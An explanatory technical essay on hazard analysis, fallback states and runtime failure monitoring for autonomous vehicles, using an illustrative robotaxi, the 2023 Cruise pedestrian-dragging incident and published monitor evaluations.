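Hazard analysis is an organised search for possible failures before they occur in use, so that engineers can design and test responses. Its main methods start from the parts of the machine, the commands that pass between them, or the machine's surroundings. A team that uses only one method will miss failures that another would have found.

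### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a design one component at a time and writes down how each could fail, what could cause the failure, what the vehicle would then do, and how anyone would find out. The row for the taxi's radar connector lists corrosion as the cause, a collision with a stopped van as the effect, and the camera comparison as the means of detection.

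Teams traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. This can rank a minor fault as high as a dangerous one. With illustrative scores of 9, 3 and 4 for a radar dropout and 3, 9 and 4 for a weak air conditioner, both come to 108, although only the radar fault could kill someone. The car industry's joint handbook of 2019 therefore replaced the product with a table in which severity counts most. ANSI, the US standards institute, also lists a supplement to the current American standard, SAE J1739-2026, called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response). It extends the worksheet to failure management by having the team consider whether the vehicle would detect the failure while driving and reach a safe state.

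FMEA covers broken parts thoroughly but usually considers them one at a time, so a power supply that feeds both radar and camera may appear as two unrelated rows. A bigger gap is harm that occurs when nothing has broken. A team can enter "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode of the perception network, but the worksheet won't help them find the scenes in which this happens. A list of components also doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether two working components could cause harm together.

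### Starting from the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For each unsafe command, the analysts work out what might cause it, which is often that the controller's internal model of the situation is wrong.

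The controller can mishandle the taxi's command to pull over to the kerb in several ways. If it omits the command after a radar failure, the taxi stays in a traffic lane at night. If it gives the command while a cyclist is alongside or somebody is lying under the car, the manoeuvre causes the harm. If it gives the command too late, the taxi starts to pull over in the middle of a junction, and if it ends the command too soon, the taxi is left across two lanes. Apart from the radar in the first case, every component may be working in all of these cases.

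The diagram can also include people and machines outside the vehicle. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Pimentel and Guska (2026) analysed robotaxi fleets at junctions where the traffic lights or the wireless network have failed. The unsafe commands they identified include timid driving by a vehicle's own controller and a remote operator's advice that a red light is green. The scenarios that lead to losses include slow communications, overloaded operators and stopped vehicles that block the rest. An FMEA of one taxi would miss most of this because the operators and other taxis are not among its components.

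Pimentel and Guska list congestion and blocked emergency responders as losses, alongside crashes and injured pedestrians. This matters because STPA finds the causes of listed losses only. It also gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on how well the analysts understand the system. Analysts may identify "the software wrongly treats the lane as clear" as a cause without learning which weather, clothing or street furniture leads to the error.

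### Starting from the surroundings

The search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 addresses that gap. Engineers can start from a known weakness, such as a camera's loss of contrast in low sun, and look for situations in the operational design domain that would expose it. They can also start from situations in accident records or test drives and work out how the system would respond. They then use random simulation and further driving to look for combinations that neither approach produced.

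The search for possible failures has no natural end, but the failures already recorded give a rough idea of how much is left to find. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures recorded. Suppose engineers have recorded 200 hazardous failures of the taxi, and 12 kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6%. If the taxi's response mishandles every failure of a new kind and 1% of the rest, it mishandles about 7% of all failures. The estimate holds only if future driving resembles the driving that produced the record, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into kinds.

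*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to abandon its trip. Many would appear in any FMEA, such as a hardware fault or a loss of internal power. Others are changes in the surroundings, such as flash ice, fog banks and objects on the road. The list also has a category for what the design did not consider, including passengers' misbehaviour and events that developers had ruled out as too improbable. Developers cannot list everything in that category in advance, but they can still give it a default response.

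### The driver who is no longer there

A developer who fits a driverless system to a conventional car may never see where the car's safety analysis relied on a driver. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists ways that drivers respond to malfunctions even though no one specified those responses. A driver presses the brake pedal much harder when the power assistance fails, holds the car straight after a tyre bursts, and uses whatever light there is to steer to a stop when the headlights go out at speed.

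Koopman, Kane and Black want developers to obtain the manufacturer's assumptions about the driver or reconstruct them. If they can do neither, they should do a new analysis of the vehicle's components and treat any defect already reported in comparable production cars as a credible malfunction. Their examples of such malfunctions include sudden acceleration, delayed braking and a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel.

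Human drivers also correct small omissions. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a driverless car that San Francisco police pulled over in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. A person who forgets the headlights usually notices sooner or later because it is hard to see, but a vehicle whose lidar works in the dark has no such prompt.

### Minimal risk conditions and emergency stops

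Once engineers have identified a failure, they have to decide what state the vehicle should end up in. The usual term for this state, "minimal risk condition", comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". *J3016* also defines the numbered levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes the taxi, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

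A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its own path, parking on the shoulder or returning to the depot. The choice depends on the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances at the time. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, so a vehicle cannot pass or fail it.

A failure mitigation strategy is a vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path after the driving system has been disabled, for instance by the loss of both power supplies or of its computers. It also covers a Level 3 car whose driver does not respond to a request to take over. This differs from reaching a minimal risk condition, although the two may look the same to an onlooker. If the taxi's radar fails and its software parks it by the kerb, the taxi has reached a minimal risk condition, but if all its computers fail and a small brake controller stops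 it where it is, that is failure mitigation. The distinction matters for assurance because the brake controller must work without anything that the main computers supply.

In *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, prefers parking outside the traffic lanes to stopping in the vehicle's path. After a broken axle, or when several redundant sensors contradict each other, the driving system itself commands a controlled stop in the vehicle's path. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once, or a cyberattack has no known countermeasure, the consortium regards the driving system as incapacitated and relies on failure mitigation.

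A vehicle should sometimes abandon an attempt to park. In the consortium's example, a car on reserve power cannot cross stop-and-go traffic to the shoulder before its battery runs out. Throughout the attempt, it must therefore keep enough power for a controlled stop, and a mechanism that needs no power must hold it still afterwards. The consortium asked standards bodies for criteria for when to abandon such an attempt.

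Stopping manoeuvres also differ in how much steering they need. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers the straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without following its lane, and the in-lane stop, in which it steers along the lane as it slows. A second part of the standard, which Kröger and Brettin describe as a draft, covers stopping on the shoulder. If the taxi brakes in a straight line for a distance d on a bend of radius r, it ends up roughly d²/(2r) outside its proper path. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, a 14-metre stop on a dry road puts it about 1 metre out. A 24-metre stop on wet leaves puts it nearly 3 metres out, which on a narrow street places it in the oncoming lane or on the pavement.

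### Responses for the taxi

The table applies the methods to six failures of the invented taxi. The responses and figures are illustrative, and each response would be wrong in some circumstances.

| Failure | Method most likely to find it | Response | When the response would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lost sensor | FMEA | Degraded mode: continue at 20 km/h and park at the next suitable place | The other sensors share the same fault |
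| Lost main computer | FMEA | Backup computer parks the taxi; if there is none, failure mitigation stops it in its path | The taxi is on a level crossing |
| Unrecognised object | Triggering conditions | Slow at once and stop short of the object unless there is clearly room to pass | The object is steam and a motorcyclist is close behind |
| Collision | STPA | Immediate stop, with no further movement until a person has confirmed that nobody is under or against the taxi | The taxi is on fire beside other people |
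| Lost communications | FMEA for the radio, STPA for the fleet | Finish the trip if the taxi needs no help, then park clear of traffic | The taxi meets a situation that it cannot resolve alone |
| City-wide signal outage | STPA | Degraded mode: treat dark junctions as all-way stops, then leave the area or park away from junctions | Other drivers do not give way |

The top speed in a degraded mode should depend on what the remaining sensors can detect. Suppose that at night, without radar, the cameras reliably detect a person in dark clothes only up to 10 metres ahead, and the taxi takes half a second to start braking. From a speed v it needs 0.5v + v²/2a metres to stop, where a is the braking rate. It can therefore stop within 10 metres from about 32 km/h on a dry road, where it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and from about 26 km/h on wet leaves, where it brakes at 4. A limit of 20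 km/h leaves a margin on both surfaces, while 30 km/h would be too fast on the leaves.

Lost communications is the hardest failure to choose a safe state for. Kröger and Brettin list a broken radio link among the reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including short interruptions that exceed what the design permits. Stopping is sensible for a vehicle that may need help at any moment. But if every taxi stops as soon as its link fails, one overloaded phone network strands the whole fleet. A taxi that can finish its trip unaided does less harm by continuing, provided it never relied on a remote person to catch its mistakes.

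The signal outage raises the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis standing at junctions. One taxi waiting at a dark junction is a nuisance, but a hundred following the same rule can block the junctions for everyone, including fire engines. Whether a state is safe for one vehicle therefore depends on how many others enter it at the same time, which an analysis of a single vehicle will not show.

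### A term without a floor

The definition of a minimal risk condition sets no maximum level of risk for a stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, explained the problem in a 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a particular driving system can reach in its present circumstances, then the system always reaches it. A system that can only stop in its lane would then qualify for Level 4, even though a system that stops in its lane when the driver does not respond has long been the standard example of Level 3.

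Smith proposes two terms. The attainable condition is the state that a particular driving system can reach, given its limitations. The expected condition is the state that a working driving system ought to reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the system needs to reach the shoulder, the expected condition is still the shoulder. Smith would count a stop in the lane as a failure of the driving system, even though it may be the best available choice.

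This seems right, and it removes a perverse effect. Under the present definition, a developer who leaves out a backup power supply also lowers the standard the vehicle has to meet. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, might belong to either. But J3016 already depends on a similar line, since it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle.

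Smith's floor mainly concerns whether the vehicle is out of the traffic lanes. It gives less guidance on a taxi parked across the doors of a fire station. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry by the British standards body, widens the purpose from reducing the risk of a crash to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". Kröger and Brettin add that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe or acceptable, only the least risky one available. They cite a proposal to judge acceptability by how often a vehicle makes manoeuvres to reach such a condition, how risky its position is, and how readily somebody resolves the stop.

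Those quantities can be combined into a daily total. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 taxis each drive 20 hours a day and stop in a traffic lane once every 500 hours of driving. That makes four stops a day across the fleet. If each lasts 15 minutes, taxis are stationary in live traffic for a total of one hour a day. The operator can halve that total by halving either the number of stops or the time it takes to clear them. A regulator could set a limit on such a figure, but the word "minimal" doesn't specify anything to measure.

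SAE does not appear to have renamed "minimal risk condition", the term used in the April 2021 edition of J3016. This may change, because the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. The newer term, "mitigated risk condition", comes from the United Nations' work on vehicle rules. An amendment of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of a draft regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such rules, the UN's vehicle forum adopted that regulation in June as No. 185.

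"Mitigated" is more accurate, since it means only that the risk is lower than it would have been. But it does not set a minimum level of safety. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the regulation's reporting rules, uses the new term and points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. The regulation also does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in such a place.

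### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the incident with a Californian regulator, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both firms' reports.

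The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light at about 9:30 pm beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the lights changed, both cars pulled away, and a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi's software detected her and correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the robotaxi kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was in front of it. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

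She left the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. About two seconds later she entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. According to Exponent, the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment. Its software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

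The front left wheel ran over her, and 1.8 seconds after the impact the robotaxi stopped with her underneath. If it had stayed there, its response would have been a hard stop, much like the one in the taxi's table. But the software had classed the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of the traffic. After about a twentieth of a second, the robotaxi moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

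She resisted the vehicle's motion enough to make a wheel spin. The software detected the slip, entered a degraded mode and gradually stopped the robotaxi 8.8 seconds after the impact, but it still had not recognised that anyone was there. The robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way. The woman was injured but survived.

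Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the errors that Exponent found behind the decision to move. The software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so an FMEA would have had no broken part to start from. With hindsight, an STPA of the pullover command leads fairly directly to the case of a person under the car, and a search for triggering conditions might have found that the lidar sensors covered little of the area near the bumper. However, Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect a vehicle to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and a team with that view could dismiss the scenario whichever method it used.

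Cruise stated that the robotaxi had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent's braking calculation implies that a machine reacting at once could have avoided the collision, though a human driver could hardly have reacted in time. The dragging is harder to excuse, since Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise commissioned both of the reports Koopman relies on, and parts of Exponent's are blacked out. He assumes that the reports show the company in the best possible light, which makes the admissions in them more credible.

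The car was trying to pull over outside the traffic lane, as Smith's expected condition calls for. A person under the car counts as a circumstance that rules out moving, but that exception helps only if the system can tell that it applies. Koopman therefore recommends that after a collision a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, and he considers a brief wait for remote staff worth blocking the lane. He suspects that criticism of earlier strandings had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. If so, pressure to avoid blocking traffic made it more likely that a car would cause worse harm by moving.

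### Stops that harm other people

*When Stopping Fails* is about harm caused by the stop itself. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports from 2022 to 2026 in a table of 11 entries and labelled each entry with one or two weaknesses in perception, planning or control. Seven entries have two labels. In total, control appears seven times, planning six and perception five.

During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. It was reasonable for them to stop, but not where they did. In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people, and it obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders moved the robotaxi by hand. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that delayed buses, light rail and streetcars.

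The table is weaker as a taxonomy. Some entries do not concern stopping, such as the car without headlights, a vehicle that drove away from police officers, and others that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines. One entry involves a food-delivery robot. Some entries describe a single event and others a recurring pattern, so the table can't show how often each kind of failure happens. The labels can also hide the cause. The table lists as a control failure a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach. This seems to be the stranding that observers blamed on an overloaded phone network. If so, improving the vehicles' control software would address the wrong problem.

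Tandon and colleagues propose vehicles that recognise police officers and road workers, follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. This would help where a person on the scene has time to direct the vehicle. It would also give the vehicle another difficult perception task, and the vehicle could make mistakes such as obeying a bystander who waves. A simpler remedy may be enough for the weather stops in Austin. An operator can mark ramps, fire-station exits and tram tracks on the map as places where a taxi must not stop unless it has to.

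### Systems that cannot stop where they are

An aircraft's safe state is on a runway, so airlines plan how to reach one before take-off. By default, a twin-engined airliner must stay within 60 minutes' single-engine flight of a suitable airport, although airlines can get approval for longer distances. Some light aircraft carry Garmin's Autoland, which takes over when the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands. A fallback that does all this is itself a demanding autonomous function.

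Many small drones return home when they lose their radio link, typically by climbing to a preset height, flying straight back to their starting point and landing. This requires a working satellite fix, a clear path and enough charge. If a drone with an airspeed of 12 metres per second flies 2 kilometres downwind in a wind of 8 metres per second, the outward flight takes 100 seconds but the return takes 500. In these conditions, a drone that turns back at half charge will not get home. Throughout the flight, its software therefore has to compare the remaining charge with the charge needed to return, and turn back or land while it still can. Underground, the straight route home may pass through rock, so the mine-inspection drone in Farrell and colleagues' report retraces its path instead.

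A ship stays afloat when its engines shut down, but wind and current still move it. It may be able to drift safely for hours in deep open water, but only for a minute or two in a harbour. When the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore in March 2024, its crew dropped an anchor, but the ship still struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge and killed six people working on it. For an uncrewed ship, the safe state might be holding position with its thrusters, anchoring in shallow water or heading slowly out to sea. Holding position and heading out to sea both need propulsion, so a ship close to land needs power and steering that keep working after a failure.

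Spacecraft have a safe state, called safe mode, that they can often maintain for days or longer. The craft typically turns off its instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its radio available and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass of Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Sending a command and receiving the reply took about nine hours, but engineers returned the craft to normal operation by 7 July. If the same fault had occurred during the flyby, the mission could have lost much of its scientific data. Waiting is also the wrong response when a craft has only one chance to fire its engine and enter orbit, so engineers usually program it to switch to backup equipment and continue the burn if a fault occurs then.

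## Detecting a failure in time

Every response in the taxi's table begins with an alarm from a runtime monitor. The monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the response to work, without raising so many false alarms that the service becomes unusable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, lists things to monitor, including sensor data, surrounding conditions, data flow, computing delays and the outputs of learned components. Each kind of check typically misses certain failures.

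### What a monitor can check

Hardware self-checks detect parts that no longer work as built. A watchdog timer restarts or shuts down a computer that stops sending it a regular signal. Memory chips store extra bits that reveal a corrupted value, and sensors number their messages so that the receiver can tell a new reading from a repeated one. If the taxi's radar sends 20 messages a second and the software treats three missing messages in a row as a fault, the software detects the corroded connector in about 0.15 seconds. But a design error passes every self-check, because two processors running the same wrong code produce matching outputs.

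A monitor can also compare sensors, as the taxi's does with radar and camera. The comparison must allow for some disagreement, since sensors differ in range and field of view, and it misses anything that blinds both sensors. Detecting a disagreement also helps only if the system acts on it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar then classified her as "other" and as a vehicle, and alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle, as unknown and, 1.2 seconds before impact, as a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was going. With hindsight, the changes were a sign of failure, and a monitor could have counted them.

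Plausibility checks test outputs against what is physically possible or permitted. For example, a pedestrian cannot move 10 metres in a tenth of a second, and a planned path should not pass through a wall. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker. Plausibility checks miss errors that look reasonable, such as a man classified as a signpost. They also miss objects that the software never detected, because there is no output to test.

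A monitor can detect an exit from the operational design domain by comparing measured conditions with written limits on place, speed, light or rain. Engineers can verify these checks in the ordinary way, but each check needs a sensor that measures the condition. The taxi can use its map to detect that it is leaving the permitted streets, but it may not detect black ice until a wheel slips. This kind of monitor also does not detect errors made inside the domain.

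Most learned components give each answer a confidence score, and a monitor can reject answers with low scores. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Both methods miss confident errors, which are common because training rewards correct answers on the training examples but does not teach the network to lower its confidence on other inputs.

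The remaining approach is to look for inputs unlike the training data. Much of the research is on this approach, and it needs a closer look once the time limit is clear.

### The time available

ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the time between a fault and the hazard it would cause if nothing intervened. Detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than this interval.

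Suppose, for illustration, that the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h on wet leaves, where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and that it takes 0.5 seconds to detect that the radar has failed and another 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes. It covers 9.7 metres in those 0.7 seconds and another 24 metres while braking, so it needs about 34 metres to stop after the radar fails.

If a stopped van is 40 metres ahead when the radar fails, the taxi stops in time. The hazard begins when the van is 24 metres away, because braking any later cannot prevent a collision. The taxi takes 1.1 seconds to cover the 16 metres to that point, and it needs only 0.7 seconds to start braking. If the van is 30 metres ahead, the taxi reaches that point in 0.4 seconds, before it starts braking, and hits the van at about 20 km/h.

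The interval therefore depends on the scene as well as the fault, and engineers have to design for the shortest interval they intend to cover. The time between checks counts against that interval. A monitor that runs once a second can take a full second to detect a fault, which already exceeds the taxi's 0.7 seconds. Some memory tests run only when the vehicle starts, so they cannot detect a fault while it is on the road.

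### Scores and thresholds for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, scores each input by how unlike the training data it is. A simple version measures properties such as an image's brightness and checks whether they fall within the range seen in training. A more elaborate version fits a probability distribution to the numbers the network computes internally for each training image. It then scores a new image by how improbable its numbers are under that distribution. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

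Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. Suppose a test contains 100 scenes that the taxi's network gets wrong and 1,000 that it gets right. A low threshold might flag 90 of the errors and 300 of the correct answers, while a high one might flag 50 errors and 20 correct answers. Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC, a single number that summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But a vehicle can use only thresholds that give very few false alarms, and two monitors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at those thresholds.

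Engineers commonly set the threshold from successful runs alone. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), researchers recorded 19 successful runs of each task and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a twentieth successful run resembles the others, its peak score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a one in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and setting off a false alarm. This method, a form of conformal prediction, works however the scores are distributed, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings break the guarantee. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most one in 1,000 runs, engineers would need 999 successful runs.

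A more basic difficulty is that a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with a network that classifies small photographs. It was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% of slightly brightened ones and 37.9% of the brightest. A detector that perfectly separated the slightly brightened images from the originals would reject about four correct answers for each error it caught, and it would accept every error on the originals. After testing six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, they concluded that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches.

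### Whether better scores mean fewer failures

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) judged three monitors in that way on a landing task. A network had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. It was wrong on about 20% of them, with a box counted as wrong if it overlapped the true runway by less than 70%. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, but could not check the weather, which the dataset did not record. Another looked for images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

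The table gives the results as shares of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
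| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that each caught errors the others missed. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was only slightly more likely to be right about an image that passed all three monitors than about an unchecked one. This comparison slightly undervalues the domain monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the domain even when the network is right about them. Still, Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

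They also deliberately corrupted the images. With the mildest level of random noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught less than a sixth of the errors. This blur evidently caused the network to make errors without moving the four measured properties far from their usual range.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports a similar result for recorded city driving. It tested monitors for a learned planner that proposes a path for the next three seconds. A path counted as a failure if it strayed on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or hit another road user whom the human driver's path avoided. The planner failed in 31% of 5,119 frames. Scores for how unfamiliar the input was had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, so they were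 almost useless as warnings. Such scores reached between 0.64 and 0.73 in a test on a different network, which draws lane maps. This suggests that their value depends heavily on the task.

Monitors trained on labelled failures did much better. One that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.90, and adding the planner's internal features did not improve it. Rejecting the riskiest fifth of frames cut the failure rate among the rest from 31% to 17%. However, scores fell to about 0.70 when the failure was passing within a metre of another road user, which is closer to actual harm. Some high scores were misleading. Monitors scored above 0.9 at predicting that the planned heading was wrong, but largely by recognising that the car was turning, since heading errors are rare on straight roads. On sharp bends, where most of these errors occur, the monitors performed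 close to chance.

A monitor's performance can vary widely from task to task. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on a real robot by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best monitor scored 0.71 at folding cloth, 0.90 at stacking plates and 0.80 at picking up cubes. Another scored 0.89 on the plates but only 0.63 on the cubes, so a result from one task is poor evidence of performance on another. Computing time also varied, and one method needed 776 milliseconds per check, more than the taxi's whole time allowance for detecting and reacting.

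Many robotics metrics also don't measure whether an alarm came in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection, even if the robot has already dropped the plate. Average detection time, reported separately, can also mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can get an excellent detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. The surgical robot test has a better measure, the delay from the marked onset of a failure to the first alarm, including computing time.

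In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) measured how early their monitor warned of simulated collisions involving Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The monitor combines messages from perception, prediction, planning and control, and each check takes 2.5 milliseconds. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in one setting and 2.8 seconds in the other. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 39 metres in 2.8 seconds, which is enough distance to stop on wet leaves before a stationary obstacle, but half of the warnings in that setting came later.

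None of these results shows that an alarm prevented harm. A driving simulation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer, because the alarms changed what the vehicle did. The researchers introduced faults that could make the vehicle miss a required checkpoint while still driving safely. A monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. Another, which checked the current state of the mission, detected 41%, yet the vehicle completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. The researchers' own monitor, which predicts where each command will lead, raised the success rate. These were failed missions and not injuries, but the result is a reason not to treat the detection rate as a measure of safety. A high detection rate predicts fewer hazardous failures only if it was measured on those failures, the alarm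 comes early enough, and the response works.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Hazardous failures are rare, so even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the taxi has one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours, and a monitor that checks once a second detects 95% of such failures. It also raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. In 1,000 hours it makes 3.6 million checks, which produce an average of 36 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so under 3% of its alarms are real.

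A fleet of 800 such taxis, each running 10 hours a day, would accumulate 8,000 hours daily and produce 288 needless responses against seven or eight justified ones. If every response were a stop in a traffic lane, the stops could easily cause more harm than the failures. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.8 million checks.

Published experiments allow very different false-alarm rates. Cheng and colleagues report recall (the share of dangerous moments flagged) at a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, which at one check a second would mean 180 false alarms an hour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages its main results over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25% of successful robot runs. These rates are reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but the results give an assessor little idea of how many failures the same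 monitor would catch on an autonomous taxi, where the alarm threshold would have to be far higher. A safety case should state the number of false alarms per hour of operation and the detection rate at the same threshold.

One remedy is a persistence check, which raises an alarm only if the warning lasts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. In practice, false warnings cluster, because a shadow that causes one will probably still be there a second later. If they were independent from one check to the next, three in a row would almost never happen. Suppose instead that one false warning in five lasts into the next check, and one in five of those into the check after that. The 36 false alarms per 1,000 hours then fall to about 1.4, and the fleet's daily total falls from 288 to about 12.

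If the monitor checks once a second, waiting for two more checks delays the warning by 2 seconds, in which the taxi travels 28 metres at 50 km/h. Checking ten times a second cuts the delay to 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres, but gives ten times as many chances of a false warning, and a false warning is more likely to persist because successive images are so alike. Requiring three detections in a row also makes the monitor miss more failures. If it detects a failure in 95% of checks, independently each time, it will detect it in three consecutive checks only 86% of the time. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, may keep resetting the count.

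Engineers can recover part of the lost distance with a graded response, in which the first warning triggers a mild action and only a confirmed warning triggers a stop. Suppose the taxi brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the 2 seconds of confirmation, and then brakes at 4. It stops 36 metres after the first warning, compared with 52 metres if it had kept its speed while waiting and 24 if it had braked fully at once. The taxi also slows slightly for every unconfirmed warning, but passengers and following drivers can tolerate this much better than a sudden stop. A graded response suits failures in which slowing down reduces the danger. It would not have helped the pedestrian under the Cruise vehicle, because any further movement was harmful.

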